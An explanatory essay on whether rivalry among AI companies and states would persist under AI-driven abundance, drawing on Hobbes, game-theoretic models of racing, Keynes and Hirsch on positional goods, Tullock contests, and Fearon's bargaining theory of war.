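# Whether competition among firms and states persists under advanced AI

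## What does it mean to say that advanced AI would end competition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Some people trying to build it expect it to make energy, materials and labour so cheap that firms and states will have much less to compete for. Their critics answer that companies will keep seeking profit and states will keep fearing each other however rich they become, and that this rivalry will affect how companies build AI and how much care they take over its safety. The disagreement is partly about economics and partly about what people compete for, which political philosophers were studying long before there were computers.

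Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has given one of the fuller versions of the hopeful view. He told WIRED in 2025 that, if everything goes well, AGI should bring "an era of radical abundance" (reported in Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*). He explained the mechanism to TIME (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). AI would help scientists develop fusion, better batteries or superconductors, which would make energy almost free. Cheap energy would make desalination cheap, ending water shortages. It would also let people split seawater into rocket fuel, which would open up asteroid mining. Hassabis allows decades for building all this.

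Perrigo objected that land is finite and that somebody would still get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis replied that he meant a world that is no longer zero-sum, "at least from a resource perspective". (A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other side's loss.) He granted that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that. His claim is therefore narrower than the slogan, since he expects AI to remove one major source of conflict but not all of them. In a later interview, which PC Gamer quoted, he added the condition that somebody has to make sure the gains are distributed fairly.

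Elon Musk goes further. He told The Economist in July 2026 that money will be irrelevant by 2036, because people want money for goods and services, and robots will produce more of both than anyone can consume. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that the investor Vinod Khosla would accept the forecast "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Musk had made a similar prediction in June, days before the stock-market listing of his company SpaceX made him the first trillionaire. He said that his fortune just represents the share he owns of companies he built, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*. But a large share in a company brings influence over what the company does. Influence is neither a good nor a service, so an abundance of both would not settle who directs the robots.

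In *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, a profile of Hassabis, Perrigo (2025) argued that AGI might create abundance and still leave companies and states with every incentive to pile up resources and compete with rivals. He wrote that the commercial promise of AI lies in controlling a technology that could automate much of the labour in a world economy worth over $100 trillion. If so, the abundance would itself be something to compete for.

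### Motives, incentives and greed

A competitive incentive is a reward for doing better than a rival or a penalty for doing worse. It applies to a firm or state regardless of what its leaders want. The distinction between incentives and leaders' wishes matters because forecasts of a peaceful future often rely on the wishes.

Hassabis is a useful case because he seems less commercially motivated than almost any other leader of a large company. He calls himself a scientist first, and DeepMind gave away AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Yet when he explained why Google was putting its own search business at risk with AI, he said, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). In June 2026 he described AI as arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment"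 in history and worried about a race to the bottom, in which competition lowers safety standards (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He can sincerely want abundance for everybody and still have to respond to what OpenAI does.

It can be very hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is trying to beat its rivals or acting on some other motive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Our principles* (2026) that the company buys huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue because it believes in universal prosperity. That may be true, but a company that cared only about beating Google would make the same purchases.

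Competition also differs from conflict and greed. Two firms compete when both want the same customer, and they can do so without hurting anyone. Conflict begins when one side tries to get its way by damaging or coercing the other. Greed, in the everyday sense, means wanting more than one's share. Two charities bidding for the same grant can compete without being greedy, while a greedy monopolist has no competitors.

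People who ask whether AI will end competition may be asking whether rivalry lasts, whether it turns violent, or whether it makes AI less safe. These questions can have different answers. Two states could remain rivals for a century without fighting, and two companies could make AI safer by competing over whose product is safest.

### Gain, safety and reputation

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave three reasons why people with no government over them would fight. They attack to take what others have, which he called competition, a narrower sense of the word than the modern one. They attack for safety, because others may attack them. He called this diffidence, which *Hobbes on Civil Conversation* (Skinner, 2018) calls a lack of trust. They also attack for reputation, which he called glory, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

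Wealth directly affects only one of these, gain. Someone who already has all the food and energy they can use has less reason to rob a neighbour.

Safety works differently. Some people, Hobbes observed, enjoy conquest and carry it further than their own security requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but with such neighbours about they cannot last long by standing on defence alone. So they too have to build up their power, and to do it early. Contented people end up behaving much like ambitious ones, and poverty plays no part in the argument. As for reputation, it depends on comparison, and making everybody richer moves nobody up the ranking. (Economists call things like rank positional goods: their value depends on having more of them than others do.)

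Abundance might still reduce fear indirectly, because fewer neighbours will try robbery if they gain little from it. Hobbes lists the desire for "commodious living" among the passions that incline people to peace. But he also expected invaders to come for whoever had planted, sown and built, so wealth makes people targets. Determining which effect is larger requires evidence as well as theory.

Hobbes doubted that a war of everyone against everyone had ever covered the whole world, but he thought rulers lived in something like it, "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighboring states. He defined war as a known readiness to fight, just as bad weather means many days when rain is likely, rather than a single shower. He also noticed that this posture did not make the rulers' subjects miserable, because it protected their industry. In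 his view, then, states could be armed and suspicious of each other and still prosper.

### Greed and fear as numbers

Game theory gives an exact way to distinguish gain from safety. Suppose two AI companies each have a powerful new model. Each can hold its model back for more testing (cooperate) or release it immediately (defect). Points measure how much each company values an outcome. If both hold back, each gets R = 3, the reward. If both release, each gets P = 1, the punishment. If only one releases, it gets T = 5, the temptation, and the company that waited gets S = 0, the sucker's payoff.

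If the rival waits, releasing is worth 5 and waiting is worth 3. If the rival releases, releasing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. Releasing is better either way, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so better intelligence about the rival would not help. The players need not be selfish either, because the payoffs can represent any goal. Two laboratories could face the same dilemma if each believed it would manage AGI more safely than the other.

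Two differences in payoff push a company towards release. Greed, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, is T minus R, which is 2 here. Fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is P minus S, which is 1 here. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a paper on cooperation among organisations, uses the two words only for these differences, not for feelings, so a company can face greed of 2 even if nobody on its staff is greedy.

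If everyone were ten times richer, the payoffs would be 50, 30, 10 and 0, and both companies would still release, because the dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S. Adding 100 points to every outcome would not change that order either.

A second trillion dollars matters less than the first, as a defender of the abundance view could fairly object, but this only narrows the gaps between the payoffs. Their order stays the same until somebody is so rich that winning adds nothing, so that T equals R. Greed is then zero, but fear is still 1. A company that releases does no worse against a cautious rival and better against a reckless one, so releasing still looks like the rational choice. Abundance would also have to make losing painless to dissolve the dilemma completely, which is a much stronger claim than the one Hassabis and Musk make about goods.

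Changes that affect only one outcome are different. An outcome in the table is stable if neither company could do better by changing only its own choice.

| Change | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both release |
| Every payoff times ten | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Both release |
| Only R rises, to 6 (stag hunt) | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both wait, or both release |
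| Only S rises, to 2 (chicken) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | One releases, the other waits |
| R rises to 6 and S to 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | Both wait |

R, the payoff to each company when both wait, might rise alone if the public bought far more AI when neither company had rushed. Neither company would then want to beat a rival that waits, which removes greed as a reason to race, but each might still fear that the other will race. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, success together is worth 2 points to each hunter, playing safe is worth 1, and a hunter who trusts the wrong partner gets nothing. With the payoffs in the table, a company should wait only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait too, so two companies with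 no wish to win can still race out of distrust.

S, the payoff for waiting while the rival releases, might rise alone if a latecomer could cheaply copy the leader. Fear of losing would then no longer give a company a reason to release, but the hope of beating a rival that waits still would. Each company would rather lose than have both release, but would prefer that the other give way. *Social Dilemmas*, an open textbook, gives the example of parents who each hope someone else will bring the food for a school party, though any of them would bring all of it rather than let the party fail. The danger is that both companies release because each wrongly expects the other to wait. With these payoffs, a company does best to release whenever it thinks the chance of its rival waiting is above one in three, so both have a reason to look determined to release.

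Waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does only when greed and fear are both negative. This analysis assumes that two players meet once, but companies meet repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that repetition lets each player punish or reward the other's earlier moves, which can bring about cooperation that a single round would not.

### Four ways competition might end

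AI might end competition through abundance, through better judgement, through a single winner, or through agreement.

To end competition, abundance would have to reduce greed and, if the argument above is right, fear as well. The claim that it would do so gains support if firms and states put less effort into beating each other as they grow richer, or if AI companies compete less once their revenues are secure. It is weakened if the richest compete as hard as ever, or start competing for things machines cannot make more of, such as land and rank.

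Better judgement means that AI gives leaders a more accurate picture of their rivals and of the likely results of their own choices. This could help a great deal in a stag hunt, where the only obstacle to cooperation is what each side believes about the other, but it would not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where neither side is making a mistake. Hobbes also gives reason for doubt, because he presents striking first as the most reasonable course for people with nobody to protect them. The case that better judgement would prevent conflict is good if most past wars and near-wars began with a misjudgement that better information would have corrected. It is weaker if the two sides often knew the facts and fought anyway, for instance because of a commitment problem, in which a deal both would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

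One company or state could end competition by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. Hobbes observed that the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining forces, and a singleton would have to make that impossible. A lead that kept widening because the leader's AI improved its own successors would be evidence that competition could end this way. Followers who kept catching up would be evidence against it, as would the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The prospect of a final winner may also make competition fiercer while it lasts. In an April 2026 post quoted by PC Gamer, written after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman said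 that the idea of "being the one to control AGI" makes people do crazy things.

Hassabis seems most torn about ending competition through agreement. He told Perrigo that he does not expect collective action on climate change to come quickly enough, and counts on technology instead. Yet when Perrigo asked what keeps him up at night, he named international standards for AI, and cooperation between countries and between companies. Hobbes advised people to give up their freedom to attack only when others do the same, since anyone who disarms alone is exposed to attack, and he thought that promises hold only where people fear the consequences of breaking them. Friendly declarations are therefore weaker evidence that competition is ending than rivals keeping a promise that holds them back, even when they would gain by breaking it, with outsiders able to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,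 has called for roughly this kind of promise under the name of pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. If a company dropped its pledge as soon as a competitor pulled ahead, that would be evidence that competition persists.

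## Would abundance leave anything to compete for?

The classic argument that people could outgrow competition comes from *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Looking past the Depression, he calculated that if capital grew by 2% a year, the world would have about seven and a half times as much of it in a century. He also thought that, with better machines, farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He predicted that by 2030 people in the advanced countries would have a standard of living four to eight times as high, and that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over.

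Keynes also expected abundance to change how people compete, because getting rich would become less impressive once people's needs were met. He thought society honoured greed because greedy people build up capital. Once nobody needed more capital, everyone could admit that the love of money is "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some people would go on chasing wealth, but nobody would applaud them.

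Keynes saw the main difficulty himself. He distinguished absolute needs, such as the need for food, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them would lift us above others. Abundance can satisfy absolute needs, but Keynes wrote that it may never satisfy relative ones, because they rise with the general standard of living. Someone who wants the biggest house in the street, for example, needs a bigger one whenever a neighbour outbuilds them.

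Keynes's forecast about income has held up well. By economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, British income per head in 2001 was already 3.7 times its 1930 level, and it has since risen above four times. But he was wrong about work. He thought three hours a day, or fifteen a week, would be enough to keep people contented, but full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice that. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

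People may work long weeks to satisfy relative needs, but they may also do so because their wages have not kept up or because they like their jobs. Housework is a better test because it is unpaid. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson describes how American families came to expect whiter sheets and more elaborate meals once they had washing machines and vacuum cleaners. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, but by the 2010s mothers and fathers together spent less than that. For a while, rising standards used up the time that the machines saved, but the hours eventually fell.

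### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He included things in fixed supply, such as top jobs, and things that get worse as more people use them, such as a quiet beach. A degree is partly positional, because it helps its holder most when the other applicants lack one. Hirsch compared competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. People can compete for these goods without envy or vanity. A family that wants a house by a quiet beach has to outbid other families even if it doesn't care about outranking them.

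The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model of how much rivals will spend on a prize like this. In its simplest form, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets their money back. Suppose two rivals want a prize worth 100 and one spends 25. If the other also spends 25, it has an even chance of winning, worth 50, and comes out 25 ahead on average. Spending 20 would leave it 24.4 ahead and spending 30 would leave it 24.5 ahead, so 25 is its best choice. The same reasoning applies to its rival, so both spend 25. Together they use up half the value of the prize to get the same even chances a coin toss would have given them.

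For n rivals and a prize worth V, let x be one rival's spending and Y everyone else's. The rival wants to maximize its expected winnings minus its spending, Vx/(x + Y) − x. It does so when the last pound it spends adds exactly one pound to its expected winnings, so VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Identical rivals spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n². With ten rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 9 and together they spend 90.

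If growth makes people value the same prize at 1,000, two rivals will each spend 250, so together they still use up half its value.

Stevenson's data on happiness suggest why someone might value an unchanged prize ten times as highly after becoming ten times richer. She reports that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise goes with about the same gain for a rich person as for a poor one, and she finds no clear point where the gains stop. If so, someone who would give up a tenth of their income for a title would still give up a tenth once they were richer. Growth would then not change the share of income that people spend on rivalry. That share would fall only if people cared less about winning, as Keynes hoped they would.

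More is wasted when a small lead in spending counts for a lot. Tullock's full model captures this by raising each rival's spending to a power, R, before working out the shares. With two rivals and R = 2, each spends 50, so together they spend the whole value of the prize. If R is higher still, the same formula implies that each rival would spend more than it could expect to win, so it would do better to stay out. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that the contest still has a solution, in which the rivals vary their spending at random. On average they spend no more in total than the prize is worth, but they can spend more in particular contests, as *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* shows.

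### What people pay to have what others cannot

Tullock's model takes the value of the prize as given. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) tested whether people value a thing more because others want it and cannot have it. In one experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt made specially for the laboratory. There were enough shirts for everyone, but in some groups the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everybody could buy and $5 when some people could not.

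An online experiment with 446 people looked into the reason. Participants made offers for an art print while one, two or three strangers each faced a coin toss that might shut them out. Participants who knew that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did offered $3.67 on average when one stranger might be shut out, and 68 cents more when three might. Those who knew that the strangers were no keener than themselves did not raise their offers. Not everyone showed this taste for exclusion. Among people facing keen strangers, 51% offered more as the number who might be shut out rose, 29% offered the same and 20% less.

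In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), Imas built a forecast on these results. He writes that exclusion nearly doubled the median offer in a further experiment with 100 people, but the published figures are $4 and $6, an increase of half. He expects machines to make ordinary goods so cheap that people spend more of their money on things whose value depends on the person providing them, such as teaching, nursing, live performance and craft. He compares this to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, although Americans eat no less. He thinks spending on things that others lack can keep growing for a very long time, because the desire for them is comparative and hard to satisfy.

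Imas also reports an experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one, apparently because people felt that an AI could always make another.

Other evidence on human-made art is mixed. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued art 62% less when it was labelled as AI-made, but they valued human-made work more only when they saw it beside AI work. For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned watercolour landscapes from artists and had an AI model produce versions of them. People bid more for the AI versions.

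The economist Philip Trammell objected, in a comment on Imas's essay, that people are hundreds of times richer than they were in the Dark Ages but still spend almost none of their income on human performers, because inventors keep giving them other things to buy. This is a serious problem for Imas's forecast about jobs. It is a weaker objection to the idea that rivalry will last, because people can also compete for rare things that machines make, such as the AI print, which was worth more as the only copy.

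### Land, computing power and capital

Cheap output can make competition fiercer among the people who sell it. Goldberg and Lam studied an online marketplace that allowed AI-made images in some of its markets. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that those markets had 88% more active sellers each month, and that the number of artists who did not use AI fell a further 23%. Buyers got better and more varied images.

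Some inputs do not get cheaper when the products made with them do. A company that drives its own costs towards zero often ends up depending on whoever controls the computing power and electricity (Fortune, *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it*, 2026). Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and are on course to use about 950 by 2030.

Better AI may even push up the price of computing power. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark cites a calculation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could do the work of a software engineer, its owner should be able to rent it out for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the price when Patel wrote. Patel thinks this would be temporary, because robots would eventually build chips for little more than the cost of the materials. Robots are unlikely to do the same for land in central London. Imas himself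 accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income.

Rudolf Laine, an AI researcher, argues that owning capital will matter more after AGI than it does now. Today, talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it easily. If AI could do the engineering, anyone with enough money could buy as much excellent engineering work as they wanted. People without capital would lose their main source of bargaining power, their work.

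Laine grants that everyone might live comfortably in such a world, but he worries that what people owned when the machines arrived would fix their rank for good. Most people would then stop competing because they could not win, while owners and states would go on competing with each other. The prospect would also give people a reason to compete harder while they could still move up.

Stevenson thinks governments can influence how gains are distributed, but her main historical example shows how long workers can wait for a share. Between about 1760 and 1840, British output per head rose while wages stagnated or barely grew, which economic historians call Engels' pause. Someone born at its start could have finished their working life before people like them benefited. She warns that AI could likewise bring astonishing output while security and status remain scarce. Sharing the gains would do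 little about status, but it could make losing less frightening, and fear of losing is the incentive to compete that extra output does least to remove.

### Do wealth and trade keep states at peace?

Keynes assumed "no important wars" in his forecast. He treated peace as a condition of abundance, whereas people who think AI will end conflict expect abundance to bring peace.

The English journalist Norman Angell made a respectable case for their view famous in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that conquest was no longer profitable because a modern country's wealth rests on credit and contracts, which an invader destroys by seizing them. A German army that looted the Bank of England, he argued, would ruin German businesses too. Four years later the European powers went to war, even though Britain was the largest buyer of German exports and Germany supplied almost half of Russia's imports.

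Angell argued that war was futile, though people often remember him as saying it had become impossible. The First World War hardly refuted his argument, but it did refute the inference that states will not fight a futile war. German generals feared that Russia, whose economy and army were growing fast, would soon be too strong to resist, so they saw its growing prosperity as a reason to fight sooner.

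The political scientist Erik Gartzke has defended a more careful version of the argument. He and Yonatan Lupu pointed out that the First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had weaker ties to the world economy than Britain or Germany, and that alliances then pulled in the others. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke compared pairs of states in the second half of the twentieth century and found less armed conflict where both were economically developed, had open financial markets and had similar foreign policy goals. Once he accounted for these factors, democracy no longer seemed to explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

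Gartzke argued that modern wealth lies largely in skills and organisation, which an invader cannot easily carry off, so it is cheaper to buy what a neighbour makes than to seize it. He also argued that open markets help states bargain, because a leader who threatens war scares investors away, and accepting that loss shows the other side that the threat is serious. But he noted that development may make states less likely to fight their neighbours over land while making them better able to fight distant countries over policy, since richer states can send forces further.

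Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, reanalysed the data in 2011. He found that Gartzke's result about democracy depended on a sample that left out some communist countries and the years before 1966, on controls for region, and on a mistake in how the model handled time. When he changed these, democracy was again associated with peace. Dafoe's criticism challenges the claim that capitalism, rather than democracy, explains the peace among democracies. It does not settle whether rich, open economies fight less. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since states that already expect peace are more willing to open their markets.

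Even if Gartzke is right about the twentieth century, AI could weaken one of his reasons, which is that wealth is hard to conquer when it depends on millions of skilled people. Wealth that depends on data centres and power stations is certainly easier to bomb and may also be easier to capture.

Wealth also does little to reduce the need to keep up with a rival's forces, because relative military power is a positional good. A thousand tanks may make a country safe from a neighbour with five hundred, but will not if the neighbour has five thousand. If growth lets both countries double their armies, neither is any safer, even if both want only to defend themselves.

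Safety is not always relative, though. Britain and France each have a few hundred nuclear warheads and Russia has thousands, yet neither tries to match it. They think they have enough to deter an attack however many Russia builds, and they can keep thinking so as long as their submarines could survive a first strike.

### Competition that does less harm

One could accept nearly all of this and still be optimistic, because rich people and rich states may compete in less harmful ways. Medieval lords raised armies to outdo their neighbours, but billionaires today can do it by paying for bigger hospital wings. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and now argue about budgets in the European Union.

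Effort spent on rivalry is not always wasted. In one example in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, rivals contribute labour and the prize is what they produce together, so trying harder leaves more to share. Competition between AI companies is partly like this, since their customers get better models. Rich societies may also waste less on contests. *Rent Seeking*, a paper on contests for political favours, concludes from a general model that the losses are smaller in high-income democracies. Direct measurements are lacking, partly because people deny taking part in these contests.

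American military spending fits the optimistic view better than it fits the simple contest model, because its share of national income fell as the country grew far richer instead of staying constant. It fell from about 9% in the early 1960s to between 3 and 4% in the early 2020s. Most of the fall came while the Soviet Union was still a rival, so its collapse cannot be the main cause. But the share rose again in the early 1980s, when relations between the two countries worsened, so the United States, though richer, still put more of its income into the rivalry when it felt threatened.

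The optimistic view is most plausible for contests whose losers can accept the result. A country that comes second in the Olympic medal table can try again in four years, but a government that thinks a rival's AI might soon be able to disarm it has much less reason to wait, and its wealth gives it more resources to fight with.

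## Would better information and judgement stop states from fighting?

If a government's fear of a rival's AI is mistaken, better intelligence might prevent a war. Whether AI could prevent wars more generally depends on why states fight. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is puzzling even when a state expects to gain from it. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree on the eventual outcome beforehand. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they failed to reach that agreement.

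Suppose states A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, such as a province, and can divide it however they like. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and A and B lose c_A and c_B from the war, whoever wins. On average, war gives A p − c_A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. War gives B 1 − p − c_B on average, so B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Both states would therefore prefer a division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

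If A has a 50% chance of winning (p = 0.5) and war costs each side 0.1, both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined costs, and the range exists however unequal their chances of winning are. If A had a 90% chance, the range would run from 0.8 to 1. B would get little from such a deal, but no less than it could expect from fighting.

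Fearon found three reasons rational states might fail to reach a bargain. They may have private information and reasons to lie about it, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal (a commitment problem), or the prize may be impossible to divide. He set aside irrational leaders, whom better advice might help. He also set aside leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer the harm, and who may already judge their own interests well.

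### Forecasts and bluffs

Two states can miss a bargain because each is too confident of winning. If they are fighting over a prize worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and both think they have an 80% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 from war, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. At these costs, a bargain exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1.2. AI would therefore only need to bring the two sides' military forecasts close enough together, even if the forecasts were still imperfect.

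Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how likely better information and judgement are to stop states from fighting in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other's signals and limits. AGI could simulate how a blockade would play out and how the other side would interpret it. If rivals' systems made similar forecasts, their diplomats would at least start from similar expectations.

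Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has, so she would rather get through it quickly, provided governments can see something of each other's progress. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is itself dangerous, because developers who rush cut corners on safety and security. Kreps concedes that a state that is open about its AI could lose out to one that keeps its own secret. In the same collection, Fearon argues that major wars are rare and unlike each other, so there is little data on which to test a forecast. Leaders may therefore be unable to tell whether an AI's predictions are better than their generals' or badly misleading.

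Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war, because states could tell each other what they know. But they have an incentive to lie. Suppose B is about to make a final offer and does not know whether war would cost A 0.1 or nothing. If war would cost A nothing, A will fight rather than accept a share below 0.5. If it would cost A 0.1, A would accept 0.4 but has an incentive to deny it. B can offer 0.5, which A would accept in either case, and keep the other 0.5. Or B can offer 0.4, which leaves B with 0.6 if A was bluffing and with a war worth 0.4 to B if A was not. The lower offer is better for B on average whenever B thinks A is more likely than not to be bluffing, so B will sometimes fight an A that told the truth.

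An AI system that could work out how much A would really lose by fighting would prevent that war. But A would have AI too, and could use it to look tougher than it is. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) recommends, among other things, that the American military look for ways to use AI in deception. Some of the information B wants may also not exist. Satellites can count tanks, but nobody can look up how much a president would risk for Taiwan, and even the president may not know.

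Secret capabilities make honesty even harder. A hidden way into an enemy's networks is valuable only while the enemy is unaware of it, so a state that reveals one to prove its strength loses that strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One of them might also enter a confrontation without realising that its rival had already broken into its systems. Fearon finds this uncertainty mildly reassuring in one respect, because if neither state can be sure that its own weapons will work, both have more reason to hesitate before starting anything complicated.

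AI probably makes war less likely where it uncovers facts that both sides can check, and more likely where it gives states new things to hide. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### Less time to decide

AI could also increase the advantage of striking first, for instance by letting an attacker disable the other side's communications in minutes. Suppose two states, A and B, each have a 65% chance of winning if they attack first and a 35% chance if their rival does, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the disputed prize by fighting. A will refrain from a surprise attack only if peace gives it at least 55% of the prize, and B will refrain only if A gets at most 45%. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer an even split to a war that either was equally likely to start.

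Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings would not help them cooperate, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

He doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders put great value on striking first in July 1914, but they had kept the peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage is more plausible, and it would narrow the range of shares that are safe from a surprise attack. If the chances were 55% and 45%, only shares between 0.45 and 0.55 would be safe, so a bluff or a misjudgement would be more likely to end in war.

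Faster decisions leave states less time to find a share in that narrow range. Rendall and his co-authors expect leaders in a crisis to face large amounts of AI-generated data and have very little time. States that fear losing their nuclear forces might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

The three authors accept that AI might be less emotional than the people it advises, which could help. But they cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed its opponent was purely rational might have made mistakes that the officials avoided. Researchers have begun to test such worries by putting language models in charge of simulated crises.

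### War between states that know everything

Even perfect information would not solve a commitment problem. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, like the yearly income from a province. Both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value income one period away at 0.9 of the same income today, income two periods away at 0.81, and so on. The whole prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. War has a one-time cost of 0.5 for each side, and the winner keeps the prize for good. A has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but both states know its chance will be 90% from next period on.

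If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning 10 and pays 0.5, so fighting is worth 4.5. If it waits, A can give it at most all of this period's income, worth 1. Next period, A could expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 from a war, so it will not settle for less, and at most 1.5 remains for B. That is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.35 to B, less than the 4.5 from fighting, so B attacks.

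War leaves both states worse off, since it is worth only 4.5 to each of them and sharing the income equally forever would be worth 5. But B has no reason to believe a promise from A to share equally, because A will be able to get much more than 5 once it is stronger.

If A's chance of winning will rise only to 60%, A can later expect 5.5 from war, which leaves up to 4.5 for B. Peace can be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to B, more than B gets by fighting. Whether B gets that much depends on how hard A bargains once it is stronger.

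| A's later chance of winning | B fights now | Peace, if A dictates later terms | Peace, if they split the saved war costs evenly | Peace, if A concedes all it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5 | 4.15 | 4.6 | 5.05 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.45 | 1.9 | 2.35 |

Fearon assumes that A will dictate terms. If A's chance of winning will rise from p₁ to p₂ and δ is the discount factor, B then attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c_B(1 − δ)². In this example, B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 56%. Even if A conceded all it could, B would attack if that chance were going to rise above about 66%. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power.

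Better forecasting makes this problem worse. If B had not known that A was about to grow stronger, B would have had no reason to attack. B may attack even if it doesn't expect A to invade later, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of much of the world's oil would have given it great influence over the American economy.

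A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving away or limiting its new strength. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory were supposed to let their rivals gain some too. With AI, a state could share a powerful system or hold back its development, in a way that rivals could verify. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, which would address the problem directly. Such commitments would do more for peace in this example than any improvement in either side's judgement.

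### Prizes that are hard to divide

Fearon thought indivisible stakes the weakest of his explanations, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell showed that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided. Two states could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the fighting, but the loser may not accept the result, which is a commitment problem.

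Only one state can be first to build AGI, but states could still divide the income from it and access to it. AI might be good at designing such deals but would be less able to make people accept them, since Fearon traces most disputes that seem indivisible to domestic politics. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that national pride could make leaders refuse to give up any sovereignty, even when coordinating with other countries requires it.

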